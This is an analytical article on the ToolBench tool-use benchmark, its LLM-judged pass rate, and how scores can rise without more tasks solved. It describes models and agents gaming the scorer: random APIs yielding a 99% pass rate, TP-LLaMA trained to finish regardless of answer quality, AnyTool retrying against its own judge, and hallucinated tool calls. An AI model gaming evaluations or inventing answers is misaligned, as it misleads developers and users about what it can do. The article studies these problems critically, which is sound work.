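# ToolBench pass rates: benchmark-specific tuning and transfer to other tool-use tests and real APIs

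## What ToolBench is and how models are trained and tested on it

A language model on its own only produces text. To report today's weather or find a hotel room, it has to use other software through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or actions from another, usually over the web. In a tool call (also called a "function call"), the model writes a structured request that names an API and fills in its parameters. A program around the model sends the request and copies the response into the text the model reads, and the model then decides what to do next.

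ToolBench is a large collection of tasks of this kind. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built it from 16,464 APIs on RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. It includes both a test and data for training models to make tool calls. The main test score is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks that an automatic scorer called ToolEval marks as passed. Researchers still use ToolBench heavily. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of the past few years, and Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, report pass rates on it for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

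Two unrelated benchmarks are named ToolBench. Two months before Qin and colleagues published the RapidAPI benchmark, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) introduced theirs in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*. It is a suite of eight software tools that range from Google Sheets to robot control. Recent papers still confuse the two. The appendix to *ToolGate* describes the RapidAPI dataset correctly but then attributes to it a "classic task set" of eight tool environments, including OpenWeather and VirtualHome, which looks very much like the suite of Xu and colleagues. Without a qualifier, the name now usually means the RapidAPI benchmark.

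### From a request to an answer

One request that Qin and colleagues wrote as a pattern for the rest comes from a user with a newborn cat. The user wants to name the cat after the basketball player Kobe Bryant and throw a party for it, and asks for cat facts and NBA news as inspiration, plus a hotel near a house in downtown Houston. Three tools are available: a news tool, a cat-facts tool and a hotel tool. A tool, in ToolBench's vocabulary, is a bundle of related APIs, so the hotel tool has one API for finding locations and another for listing properties. A successful run could go like this:

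1. The model writes a short "thought" (begin with the cat facts), names the API "Get all facts about cats", and receives a list of facts.
2. It calls "Get all NBA news" and receives headlines.
3. It calls the location search with "Houston Downtown" as the parameter and receives a code for the area.
4. It passes that code to the property list and receives hotels with prices.
5. It calls a special function, "Finish with Final Answer", whose one parameter holds the reply: some cat names, the headlines, a hotel.

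At step *t*, the model receives the instruction and the history *a*₁, *r*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, and produces the action *a*ₜ. Each *a* consists of a thought, an API name and parameters, and each *r* is the API's real response. The user sees only the text in the last step.

ToolBench also provides a finishing action with no parameters, "Finish by Giving Up", for cases where the APIs cannot do the job. A model might need it in the cat example, because the property list in the fourth step has "Deprecated" in its name and may well return an error.

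The procedure that drives the model determines what happens after such an error. Under ReAct, the model alternates reasoning and tool calls along a single path, so it can try another API after the error but cannot return to an earlier point. Qin and colleagues found that the model often got stuck, repeatedly calling the same API incorrectly or calling APIs that did not exist. They therefore devised DFSDT, a depth-first tree search in which "giving up" ends only the current branch. The program then returns to an earlier point in the run, shows the model the actions it has already tried there, and prompts it for a different one. The search stops as soon as one branch reaches a final answer. A textbook depth-first search would generate several candidate actions at each point and rank them, which takes on the order of *n* log *n* model calls for *n* candidates. Qin and colleagues skipped the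 ranking because the first candidate usually ranked highest anyway. If the model never gives up, DFSDT is equivalent to ReAct.

Going back is cheap when the calls only look things up. (A program can drop a branch in which the model sent an email, but the email has gone.)

To check whether the search justified its extra compute, the team ran ChatGPT with both methods on 1,000 instructions of each of ToolBench's three types. Plain ReAct passed 29.3% on average, and DFSDT passed 48.8%. For a fairer comparison, the team also restarted ReAct until it had used as much compute as DFSDT and counted a pass if any run succeeded, which raised ReAct's average to 39.9%. So about half of the gain came from more attempts, and the rest from the way DFSDT organises them.

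### How ChatGPT wrote the data

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench almost entirely with one model, the ChatGPT version gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. They first crawled 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, then removed APIs that did not work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web-page code. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs in 49 categories, such as sports, finance and weather.

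To create the instructions, the team sampled a few APIs at a time, gave ChatGPT their documentation and three example instructions written by human experts, and asked for ten user requests that these APIs could serve. The prompt required each request to need two to five APIs, run to at least thirty words, avoid naming the APIs, and include invented but specific details, such as a street name instead of "an address". ChatGPT also listed the APIs each request needed, and the team discarded requests that relied on APIs outside the sample, leaving just under 200,000.

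Randomly chosen tools are seldom related, so for requests with several tools the team sampled two to five from one RapidAPI category, or from one "collection", a looser grouping that can span categories. Writing requests to fit tools already chosen can still produce strange ones. One of the examples that human experts wrote for ChatGPT to imitate asks for cricket articles on the health benefits of sport and for the chemical elements associated with exercise. People rarely want those two things together, but a writer given a cricket news API and a periodic-table API has to find a reason to call both.

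Finally, for each instruction it had written, ChatGPT used DFSDT and live calls to RapidAPI to search for a path of actions that ended in a final answer. Each instruction and its path became a training example. The first version of the paper used 12,657 pairs. According to the change log of the project's code repository, *ToolBench*, the team enlarged the set on 30 August 2023, and it now holds 126,486 pairs with 469,585 real API calls, or about 3.7 calls per pair.

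### Training on the data

Qin and colleagues trained a model called ToolLLaMA on these pairs. They started from the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an openly available language model from Meta, and extended the length of text it could handle from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (word pieces) because API responses are long. They trained for two passes over the data and kept the snapshot that did best on a development set.

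This is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen examples so that it becomes more likely to produce text like them. The examples here were ChatGPT's solution paths, so ToolLLaMA learned to imitate ChatGPT on these tasks. Later projects on ToolBench often go beyond imitation. In preference optimisation, the trainer supplies a better and a worse attempt at the same task and adjusts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *ToolOmni* (2026), for example, trains a small Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at one task (five in this work) and rewards each relative to the others.

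Live APIs return different data from one day to the next, so Qin and colleagues could not write a fixed answer key for ToolBench. Instead, an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, decides which attempts are good. The judge was ChatGPT in 2023, and *ToolOmni* uses GPT-5.

### The six test groups

The test divides tasks by the tools they need. I1 tasks need a single tool, though often several of its APIs. I2 tasks need several tools from one category, and I3 tasks need several tools from one collection. *ToolWeaver* (2026) gives the example of a trip-planning collection, which might draw on flights, hotels and maps. Some papers call the three types G1, G2 and G3.

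Qin and colleagues then crossed these types with three levels of novelty. At the "instruction" level, the request is new but its tools appear in the training data. At the "tool" level, the tools are new but other tools of the same category appear in training. At the "category" level, the whole category is new. For I1 and I2, the team set aside six of the 49 categories for testing and trained on the other 43. They left out three of the nine combinations because training on several tools at a time already mixes tools within a category (I2) or across categories (I3). In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) count 1,100 tasks in the remaining six groups, with 200 in each group except I3, which has 100.

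The table gives the pass rates from the first version of the paper, in per cent, with DFSDT for both models.

| Group | Tools per task | New at test time | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Instruction | one | the request | 68 | 78 |
| I1-Tool | one | the tool | 80 | 84 |
| I1-Category | one | the tool and its category | 75 | 89 |
| I2-Instruction | several, same category | the request | 47 | 51 |
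| I2-Category | several, same category | the tools and their category | 56 | 58 |
| I3-Instruction | several, same collection | the request | 40 | 57 |

ToolLLaMA did better on new tools than on the tools it had trained with, probably because the test groups with new tools were easier. Its teacher, ChatGPT, had no ToolBench training and shows the same pattern. The gap between the two models is more informative. It is 10, 4 and 17 points on tools familiar to ToolLLaMA, and 4, 14 and 2 points on new ones. The gap does not consistently widen on new tools, which is evidence that ToolLLaMA did more than memorize a list of APIs.

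"Unseen" has a narrow meaning here, though. The new tools come from the same marketplace, their documentation has the same layout, and ChatGPT wrote the requests from the same prompts. The standard test also gives each model the reference APIs, the handful from which ChatGPT wrote the task, so the model never has to search the marketplace. In a separate run, Qin and colleagues replaced these with the top five suggestions of a retriever, a small search model they had trained on ToolBench's own pairs of requests and APIs. ToolLLaMA's average pass rate fell from 61.0% to 57.2%.

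### The results of 2023

In the revised paper of October 2023, Qin and colleagues reported average pass rates of 66.7% for ToolLLaMA, 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, all with DFSDT. Vicuna and Alpaca, which other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA for general conversation, passed no tasks, despite considerable work on their prompts. ToolLLaMA, a small open model, had apparently matched ChatGPT, the commercial system whose outputs it was trained on. The published version of *ToolLLM*, from the 2024 ICLR conference on machine learning, credits ToolLLaMA with a "remarkable ability" to carry out complex instructions and to generalise to unseen APIs, including those of another dataset, APIBench.

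These figures are old, and current models score far higher. With the method of Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 passes between 85% and 93% of tasks, depending on the type. The older figures are still instructive because they changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, ToolLLaMA averaged 61.0% and ChatGPT 69.6%. Within a few months, ToolLLaMA went from almost nine points behind ChatGPT, its teacher, to two points ahead. In that time, the training set grew tenfold, LLaMA-2 became the base model, and the team released a new version of ToolEval. More data and a better base model could have made ToolLLaMA more skilful, but they can't explain why ChatGPT's average fell by five points, since ChatGPT wasn't trained on ToolBench in either version. Changes to the scorer, the live APIs or ChatGPT itself might explain that drop.

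The procedure around the model matters even more. With the same weights, the first version's ToolLLaMA passed 61.0% of tasks using DFSDT and 15.0% using ReAct. Vicuna and Alpaca passed none, which Qin and colleagues took as a sign that ordinary instruction-following does not extend to tools. That may be right, but under the first version's rules a run had to end with the "final answer" action to count, so a model that could not produce a call in the required format would score zero however well it understood the request.

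Xu and colleagues found several causes of such failures on their own benchmark. LLaMA failed on 61% of a hundred weather queries. In 22% of all queries it chose the wrong API, in 32% it chose the right one but filled in wrong values, and in 7% its output could not be executed. Training could fix the last problem by teaching the model a format, but choosing among APIs it has never seen takes some understanding of documentation. A ToolBench pass rate combines all of these failures with the effects of the search procedure and the judge, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't show what has improved.

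## How the pass rate is computed and how it can rise without more tasks being solved

The scores in the revised *ToolLLM* paper come from a version of ToolEval that the team released on 29 September 2023, according to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In this version, a model no longer has to give a final answer to pass. It can also pass by giving up or refusing, if the judge thinks it had good reason to. The pass rate can therefore rise without the model solving more tasks.

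### ToolEval's rules

The judge first decides whether a task is solvable. Qin and colleagues count a task as solvable if at least one API could help. A task is unsolvable if, for example, all the APIs are irrelevant to the request, or the request contains invalid information such as a bad email address. The request about the newborn cat would count as solvable even if the hotel tool were out of order, because the cat-facts tool would still help.

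The judge then looks at what the model did and returns one of three verdicts.

| Task | What the model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Resolved the request completely | Pass |
| Solvable | Received useful data, but refused or answered incompletely | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave up after only a few calls, or after receiving useful data | Fail |
| Solvable | Tried all the APIs, received nothing useful, and then gave up, refused or missed the request | Pass |
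| Solvable | Gave an answer that the judge cannot assess | Unsure |
| Unsolvable | Gave up or refused | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Resolved the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Made up an answer | Fail |

The pass for a fruitless but thorough search is presumably there because a model shouldn't lose marks when a service on RapidAPI is down. The judge gives at least four verdicts on each attempt and the majority counts. (The example command in the README asks for seven.)

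Later descriptions of the scorer are cruder than these rules. According to Guo and colleagues, any answer passes if the judge labels the task unsolvable, so even a made-up answer to an impossible request passes, which the written rules forbid. If the task is labeled solvable, an answer passes if the judge decides it solves the task and fails if the judge decides it doesn't. If the judge is unsure, the script passes or fails the answer at random. When the judge is unsure whether the task is solvable, an answer judged to solve it passes, and any other answer passes or fails at random.

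The win rate depends on these verdicts. A passing attempt automatically beats a failing one, and the judge compares two attempts only when both passed or both failed. The judge's criteria include how much information the answer contains, how accurately it reports what went wrong, and how many potentially useful APIs the model tried.

### Two formulas and a test with random APIs

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, were the first of these groups to write the rule down as a formula and attack it. AnyTool is an agent built on GPT-4 that searches the whole collection of APIs for itself, so its makers had to score a system that chooses its own tools. They gave ToolEval's pass rate as

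pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved),

where each term is a number of tasks and the denominator covers all of them. The judge decides what is unsolvable by looking at the APIs that the retriever has picked. A retriever that offered nothing but currency converters for the cat request would make that request unsolvable, and the system would pass. To see how far this could go, the team picked the APIs for each request at random. GPT-4, as judge, labelled nearly everything unsolvable, and the pass rate came out at 99.0%.

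Their replacement drops the judgement about solvability and asks only whether the answer resolves the request:

pass rate = solved / (solved + unsolved).

If *u* is the share of tasks labelled unsolvable and *s* is the share of the remaining tasks that the model solves, the original pass rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)*s*. When *s* is 10%, increasing *u* from 15% to 30% raises the pass rate from 23.5% to 37%, even though the model is no better at solving tasks. The increase is largest for weak models because more of their failures are counted as passes. The formula also narrows the gaps between models. When *u* is 40%, a model that solves half of the solvable tasks scores 70%, and one that solves a quarter of them scores 55%.

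### The same tasks with different labels

The random test exploits the retriever, which the standard ToolBench test does not use. Figures published by Guo and colleagues show that *u* can still differ and change the ranking in the standard test, even though every model gets the same reference APIs. In February 2024 they ran one version of ChatGPT on the 200 I1-Instruction tasks six times, three times along a single path and three times with tree search, and listed the judge's labels next to each score.

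| Run | Tasks unsolvable | Tasks unsure | Answers solved | Answers unsure | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, 1 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0 |
| Single path, 2 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5 |
| Single path, 3 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5 |
| Tree search, 1 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5 |
| Tree search, 2 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5 |
| Tree search, 3 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0 |

On the same 200 tasks with the same tools, tree search raised the average pass rate from 34.0% (68 tasks) to 50.7% (about 101 tasks). Solved answers rose only from about 18 to about 20, while the number of tasks that the judge called unsolvable nearly doubled, from about 31 to 60.

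Each label's contribution can be estimated by assuming that half of the unsure cases pass, as a random draw implies, and that all the solved and unsure answers belong to solvable tasks. The labels then yield about 59 passes for the single path and 97 for tree search. Of the roughly 39 additional passes, about 30 come from unsolvable tasks, 8 from unsure cases and 1 from a solved answer.

This reconstruction is approximate. For the first two single-path runs, the labels allow at most 62 and 61 passes, even if every random draw favors the model, but the reported rates correspond to 66 and 63. The script must have done something that the published description omits. The gap is only a few tasks, though, and the doubling of unsolvable labels doesn't depend on it.

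Noise in the judge probably doesn't fully explain why the labels changed, because the judge labeled 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable in the single-path runs and 54 to 68 in the tree-search runs. Something in tree-search output, such as a longer trail of failed calls, may make the judge more likely to label a task unsolvable, but Guo and colleagues don't test this. They conclude more broadly that ChatGPT isn't capable enough to evaluate tool use, and the win rates support them. The second tree-search run had a pass rate 13.5 points higher than the first single-path run, but won only 48.0% of the comparisons between them.

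### Scoring the models again

Du and colleagues used their own formula to score ToolLLaMA, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4, all with the reference APIs and DFSDT. The table compares their results with those in the revised *ToolLLM* paper. Each I1 or I2 figure is the mean over the test groups of that type.

| Model | Scoring | I1 | I2 | I3 | All six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
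| ToolLLaMA | revised ToolEval | 60.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| ToolLLaMA | solved tasks only | 32.8 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 25.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | revised ToolEval | 60.0 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | solved tasks only | 42.6 | 28.7 | 15.8 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4 | revised ToolEval | 66.2 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 | solved tasks only | 45.7 | 39.1 | 18.4 | 38.9 |

ToolLLaMA goes from leading ChatGPT by two points to trailing it by eight, and it trails in all six groups. The eight-point gap is close to the one in the first version of the paper, which used the earlier rule. The claim that a small open model had matched ChatGPT, its teacher, therefore depends on one version of the scorer.

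The formula may not account for the whole difference, because Du and colleagues changed several other things at once. They replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge. They reran every model months after the original tests and allowed at most ten API calls per task. They also reviewed the 1,100 test tasks by hand and kept 632. They removed requests that lack essential information (an unspecified phone number, "my friend") or contain fake parameters, such as web addresses that don't exist. The original prompt told ChatGPT to invent details, which probably explains the fake parameters. They also removed requests that name a particular API and some that were too broad to judge, so not every discarded task was impossible.

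The effect of filtering the tasks can be checked separately from the other changes. Under the new formula, ToolLLaMA with its own retriever scored 20.4% on the full set of 1,100 tasks and 22.9% on the filtered set. The corresponding figure in the revised *ToolLLM* paper was 67.3%, so the choice of tasks explains very little of the fall. There are no such results for ChatGPT on the full set, so it is unclear whether filtering helped to reverse the order of the two models.

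Under the revised ToolEval, all three models do better on tasks that need several tools than on tasks that need one. The first version of the paper reported the opposite, as do Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues' filter removed 35% of the single-tool tasks (I1) and 49% and 62% of the two multi-tool groups (I2 and I3), which suggests that the multi-tool groups had a larger share of defective requests. If a model is counted as passing when it fails to complete a defective request, those groups will have high pass rates.

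The advantage of tree search also shrinks. In the revised paper, DFSDT added 24.6 points to ChatGPT's average over ReAct. Du and colleagues found a gain of 5.2 points over single-path reasoning, and only 1.6 points on I1-Instruction, or about two tasks in 115. That fits the one or two extra solved answers in the repeated runs above. But with simulated APIs and a fixed list of solvable tasks, Guo and colleagues still measured a gain of about 16 points from tree search for the same ChatGPT version.

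Researchers have since used "pass rate" for different quantities. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a model provides an answer within a limited number of steps, which is close to the earliest rule. *EcoAct* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the 632 filtered tasks and the evaluation script from AnyTool, and reports 16.0% for GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct. The revised *ToolLLM* paper reports 57.2% for an earlier GPT-4 with ReAct. These two figures are not directly comparable because they were scored differently, and the models and supplied APIs also differ.

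### Retrieved APIs against reference APIs

In the revised paper, ToolLLaMA passed slightly more tasks with the APIs its retriever suggested (67.3%) than with the reference APIs (66.7%). Qin and colleagues explained that the retriever often finds similar APIs that work better than the reference ones. Another explanation is that a poorer list of APIs makes more tasks unsolvable, and the scoring rules count unsolvable tasks as passed.

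Under a formula that gives no such credit, the order reverses, and pass rates are higher with the reference APIs than with retrieved ones. Du and colleagues measured 22.9% for ToolLLaMA with retrieved APIs and 25.6% with reference APIs. For GPT-4, the rates were 31.8% and 38.9%. The first version of the *ToolLLM* paper, which used a stricter rule, also reported better results with the reference APIs.

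ToolLLaMA's differences, including the original lead of 0.6 points, are small enough to be noise on tests of this size. GPT-4's results are more informative because its loss varied so much between task types. On single-tool tasks it did about as well with retrieved APIs (46.7%) as with reference APIs (45.7%), but on multi-tool tasks its pass rate fell from 39.1% to 24.0% on I2 and from 18.4% to 2.6% on I3. The original explanation may well be right for requests that need one tool, where a good substitute is enough. When a request needs several tools, the retriever has to find something suitable for every part, and the whole task can fail if it misses one.

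### How often the judge agrees with people

All these scores depend on a language model's verdicts, and the published figures for its reliability are far apart.

| Source | Judge | What people checked | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ChatGPT | pass verdicts | 87.1 |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | whether the answer resolves the request | 73.9 |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | whether the answer resolves the request | 96.5 |
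| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | whether the task is solvable | 65.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | whether the answer solves it | 68.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | whether the task is solvable | 80.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | whether the answer solves it | 74.0 |

The samples partly explain the spread. Qin and colleagues sampled 300 test instructions per method and had people annotate passes for ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4, each with DFSDT. Du and colleagues used only AnyTool's own solutions to I1-Instruction tasks. Their two percentages fit 85 and 111 agreements out of 115, the number of tasks left in that group after filtering. These are single-tool tasks, and AnyTool had already revised its solutions in response to GPT-4's verdicts, so the 96.5% agreement may not carry over to other models or harder tasks. Guo and colleagues' sample was more varied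 but small, with 100 questions about solvability and 50 about answers. The difference between 68% and 74% is only three answers.

Even a perfect score in such a check would not show that the pass rate measures solved tasks, because a person who applies ToolEval's rules will also pass a justified refusal, which leaves the user without an answer. The 65% figure for solvability matters most for the inflation of the pass rate, since under the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe, each task labelled unsolvable automatically counts as a pass.

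Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four current tool-use benchmarks, not including ToolBench. Three experts read the full record of 496 attempts and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some of these benchmarks use fixed checks instead of a language model, and those checks also made errors, such as rejecting a valid result that didn't exactly match the expected one. On LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, a wider spread than the gap between ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 in either column of results above.

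### The case for crediting a justified refusal

If only solved tasks count, an honest report that the hotel service is down gets the same mark as an invented hotel, although any user would prefer the honest report. If a developer trained a model on that score, and the judge sometimes accepted an invented hotel, training would favour invention. ToolEval's written rules are better in this respect because they count the honest report as a pass and the invented hotel as a failure.

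Du and colleagues avoid the problem by removing unsolvable tasks from the test. This works as long as the remaining tasks stay solvable, which nobody can guarantee with live APIs. It also means the test doesn't measure how well an assistant handles requests that the available tools can't fulfill, which people do make.

A better solution is to credit refusals in a separate score. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes such a test with 1,749 requests. Of these, 575 are complete, 599 leave out information that the tools need, and 575 come without a tool that they need. GPT-4o judges by a majority of five votes whether the response solves the request, and a separate measure records whether the model noticed what was missing. In 261 of the cases with a missing tool, a person could do the tool's job, so asking for help may be better than refusing. Vaghasiya and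 colleagues likewise recommend separate scores for calling tools correctly, completing the task and verifying the outcome. With separate scores, a system that received random APIs and refused every request would score well on noticing missing tools but close to zero on solving tasks.

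## How training data and methods come to match the scorer

Random APIs raised the pass rate without any training. Training can also inflate it, because the same process produced ToolBench's training data and its test. A model trained on this data learns general tool-use skills, but also conventions and habits that raise its score only on this test.

### What the data and the test have in common

The closest link between ToolLLaMA's training data and its scorer is ChatGPT, which wrote the requests, produced the solutions that ToolLLaMA imitates and judged ToolLLaMA's attempts. A model can learn skills from those solutions that are useful with any set of tools, such as splitting a request into calls and passing the result of one call to the next. It can also learn habits that suit only requests like ChatGPT's. Qin and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to include the parameters each API needs in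 the request, so the training data does little to teach a model to ask for a missing date or address. The model may also copy ChatGPT's way of phrasing a final answer, which would raise the score only if ChatGPT rates answers in its own style more highly.

The team also kept only the solutions that passed, which covered about 64% of the requests. This filter removes bad demonstrations, which should help a model on any tool-use task, but it also removes most examples of what to do when a task can't be done. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, saw a likely consequence when they increased a model's ToolBench training set from 1,000 to 5,000 examples. The model completed more tasks, but its rate of "tool hallucinations" stayed level or rose slightly. The term covers calls to irrelevant or non-existent tools, pointless repeats, malformed calls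 and calls with invented values. They suspect the model overfitted to data that contains few failures.

The training and test data also share a source of APIs and a format. Reading documentation and writing a well-formed call are skills that carry over to other APIs. The rule that a run counts only if it ends with "Finish with Final Answer" is specific to ToolBench, and a model trained on thousands of examples of it has an advantage over one first given it in the test prompt.

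Finally, the reference APIs make the test resemble the training runs. When ChatGPT solved a training request, it was given the small sample of APIs it had used to write that request, and the standard test gives each model the same kind of list. A model can learn from this how to order and combine tools, but it can also learn that almost any tool it is given is worth calling. That assumption helps on ToolBench but is a poor fit for an assistant with dozens of unrelated tools.

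### The difference from contamination

Benchmark-specific optimisation works through what the training and test items have in common, so none of these links requires a test item to leak into the training data. If test items do leak, which researchers call contamination or data leakage, a model can score well by recalling answers it has already seen. Qin and colleagues held the test requests out of training, and because the APIs are live, a memorised answer would often be out of date anyway.

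Memorisation and adaptation need different checks. Fresh test requests, written by ChatGPT from the same prompts, would expose a model that had memorised the old ones, but not one that had adapted to ChatGPT's requests, the finishing functions or the judge, because the new test would still use all three. Searching the training data for overlapping text would also miss this adaptation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that such searches catch some direct leakage but miss paraphrases, and that they cannot establish whether two models, such as a judge and the model it marks, behave independently.

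### TP-LLaMA and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People choose a measure because it tracks something they care about, but someone who optimises for the measure directly may raise it without changing the thing it was meant to track.

ToolBench's earliest pass rate measured whether a run ended with a final answer. That was a reasonable sign of success as long as failing models tended to give up or get stuck. It became less reliable when Chen and colleagues trained a model, TP-LLaMA, on data that favoured steps leading to a final answer. They had noticed that ToolLLaMA's training used only the successful path from each of ChatGPT's search trees and threw the failed branches away. Their method puts those branches to use:

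1. Take the trees that contain at least one failed branch. There are 42,192 of them.
2. Follow the successful path from the start. Wherever the tree forks, pair the step that stayed on this path (preferred) with a step that left it (rejected). This yields 69,393 pairs.
3. Fine-tune LLaMA-2 on 11,142 examples from successful paths.
4. Train the result on 8,202 of the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

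For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*)] − β log [π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*)] ),

where *x* is the request and the run so far, *w* is the preferred step, *l* is the rejected step, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of the third stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, here 0.5. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one than the frozen copy did.

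Some of these pairs train the model in habits that are useful with any API. In one, a user wants the details, reviews and offers for a phone charger, and the model has already fetched the details and reviews. The preferred next step fetches the offers, and the rejected one fetches the details again. But a step is labeled "preferred" because its branch reached a final answer, so the pairs also train the model to finish, whether or not the answer is any good.

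The main test had much the same target. Chen and colleagues counted a run as passed if it called the final-answer function within 200 actions and the answer contained no words from a list that included "sorry" and "apologize". No judge checked whether the answer resolved the request. They also ran the models again with two versions of GPT-3.5 as the judge, using a version of the second definition, and reported the results in an appendix. The table gives average pass rates in per cent, all with tree search.

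| Model | Finished with an answer | Re-test, judge gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | Re-test, judge gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 49 | 32 | 51 |
| LLaMA-2 after stage 3 only | 53 | 29 | 50 |
| TP-LLaMA | 65 | 36 | 53 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because that model learned from the same pool of trees and lacks only the preference training. ToolLLaMA's 49% comes from stored answers, produced when the APIs were in a different state. Preference training added 12 points under the first definition, and 7 or 3 points in the re-test, depending on the judge. On about 1,100 tasks, a 3-point gap could easily be chance, but the 7-point gap probably reflects some real improvement.

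Chen and colleagues give two reasons why TP-LLaMA's lead over ToolLLaMA shrank. One is that TP-LLaMA tends to attempt a partial answer where ToolLLaMA gives up, which matters less once a judge considers whether the task is solvable. The other is that their RapidAPI accounts had tight limits, in some cases five calls a month, which left fewer valid multi-tool tasks, where TP-LLaMA does best. The re-test can't separate these two effects. It still favours TP-LLaMA in one respect, because it fails every run that gives up, whereas ToolEval's written rules pass such a run if giving up was justified.

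An example from the TP-LLaMA paper shows why it is hard to say how much of the gain is real. A user organising a film festival wanted award-winning films from Vimeo, people to invite as judges, and a streaming link for a particular YouTube video. The Vimeo APIs were down. The model without preference training went through eight branches, kept trying Vimeo and gave up without calling the YouTube API. TP-LLaMA tried Vimeo twice, then moved on to YouTube and returned the link. Meeting one of the three requests is better than meeting none, and moving on from a dead service is useful. But the user would also want to know that the other two had failed, and under the main test's rule an answer that said "sorry, Vimeo is unavailable" would not have passed.

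TP-LLaMA's lead is more modest on other measures. ChatGPT preferred its attempts to a reference run in 65% of comparisons, against 61% for the model without preference training. TP-LLaMA also needed fewer steps per finished run, 22.6 instead of 32.1, although a model that stopped at partial answers would also finish sooner.

The amount of training data may be another link to the test. Chen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of training-set sizes in small-scale experiments and found that larger sets could hurt. With roughly four times as many examples of the first kind and five times as many pairs, the pass rate on I3-Instruction was 36%, compared with 61% for the final model, so they chose the smaller sets. If these experiments used requests from the test groups, as the name I3-Instruction suggests, the test influenced the training without any test item entering the training data.

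### Training a model to hold back

Xu, Zhu and colleagues tried to correct the habits that models learn from ToolBench's filtered data. Their method, Relign, gives the model two more actions, asking the user for information and asking for different tools. They took 10,000 ToolBench training tasks, removed a parameter from 3,000, swapped the tools for unsuitable ones in another 3,000, and trained the model to respond to each change with the matching new action. They then ran a round of DPO that ranked correct calls above holding back, and holding back above hallucinated calls.

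They tested the result on 958 tasks: 348 from Guo and colleagues' list of solvable tasks, 262 with a missing parameter and 348 with the wrong tools. They reported both the ordinary pass rate and a "reliable" pass rate, which subtracts the tasks whose result depended on a hallucinated call.

| Model | Pass rate | After Relign | Reliable pass rate | After Relign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 75.4 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 69.1 |
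| LLaMA 3.1 | 82.6 | 87.7 | 65.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 65.1 | 73.0 |

For all three models, the reliable pass rate rose more than twice as much as the ordinary one. ToolLLaMA's ordinary pass rate rose only 1.5 points, although its share of hallucinated calls fell from 56.5% to 18.3%. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have seen little reason to train a model to hallucinate fewer calls.

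ToolLLaMA may have inherited its habit of hallucinating calls from its teacher rather than learned it from ToolBench. GPT-3.5, from the same family as the teacher, hallucinated 63.4% of its calls on these tasks, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o. Relign's altered training tasks also resemble its altered test tasks, and GPT-4o both sorted the calls for the DPO pairs and marked the test. People agreed with 92.7% of GPT-4o's hallucination verdicts, so the judge is unlikely to explain such a large drop, but models could still do worse on kinds of missing information that the training tasks did not cover.

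### AnyTool's retry loop

A system can also fit the scorer without any training. Du and colleagues, who exposed the flaw in the original pass-rate formula, tied their own agent closely to the judge. AnyTool works in a loop:

1. A hierarchy of search agents goes through RapidAPI's categories, then the tools in them, then the single APIs, and collects up to 64 candidates.
2. A solver tries to resolve the request with these candidates.
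3. GPT-4 reviews the answer. If it finds the request unresolved, or if the solver gave up, the program passes the reason back to the search agents.
4. The agents add more candidates, the program removes those that the solver reported as useless, and the solver tries again.

The loop ends when GPT-4 accepts an answer or the number of retries reaches a limit. GPT-4 then also awards the final mark.

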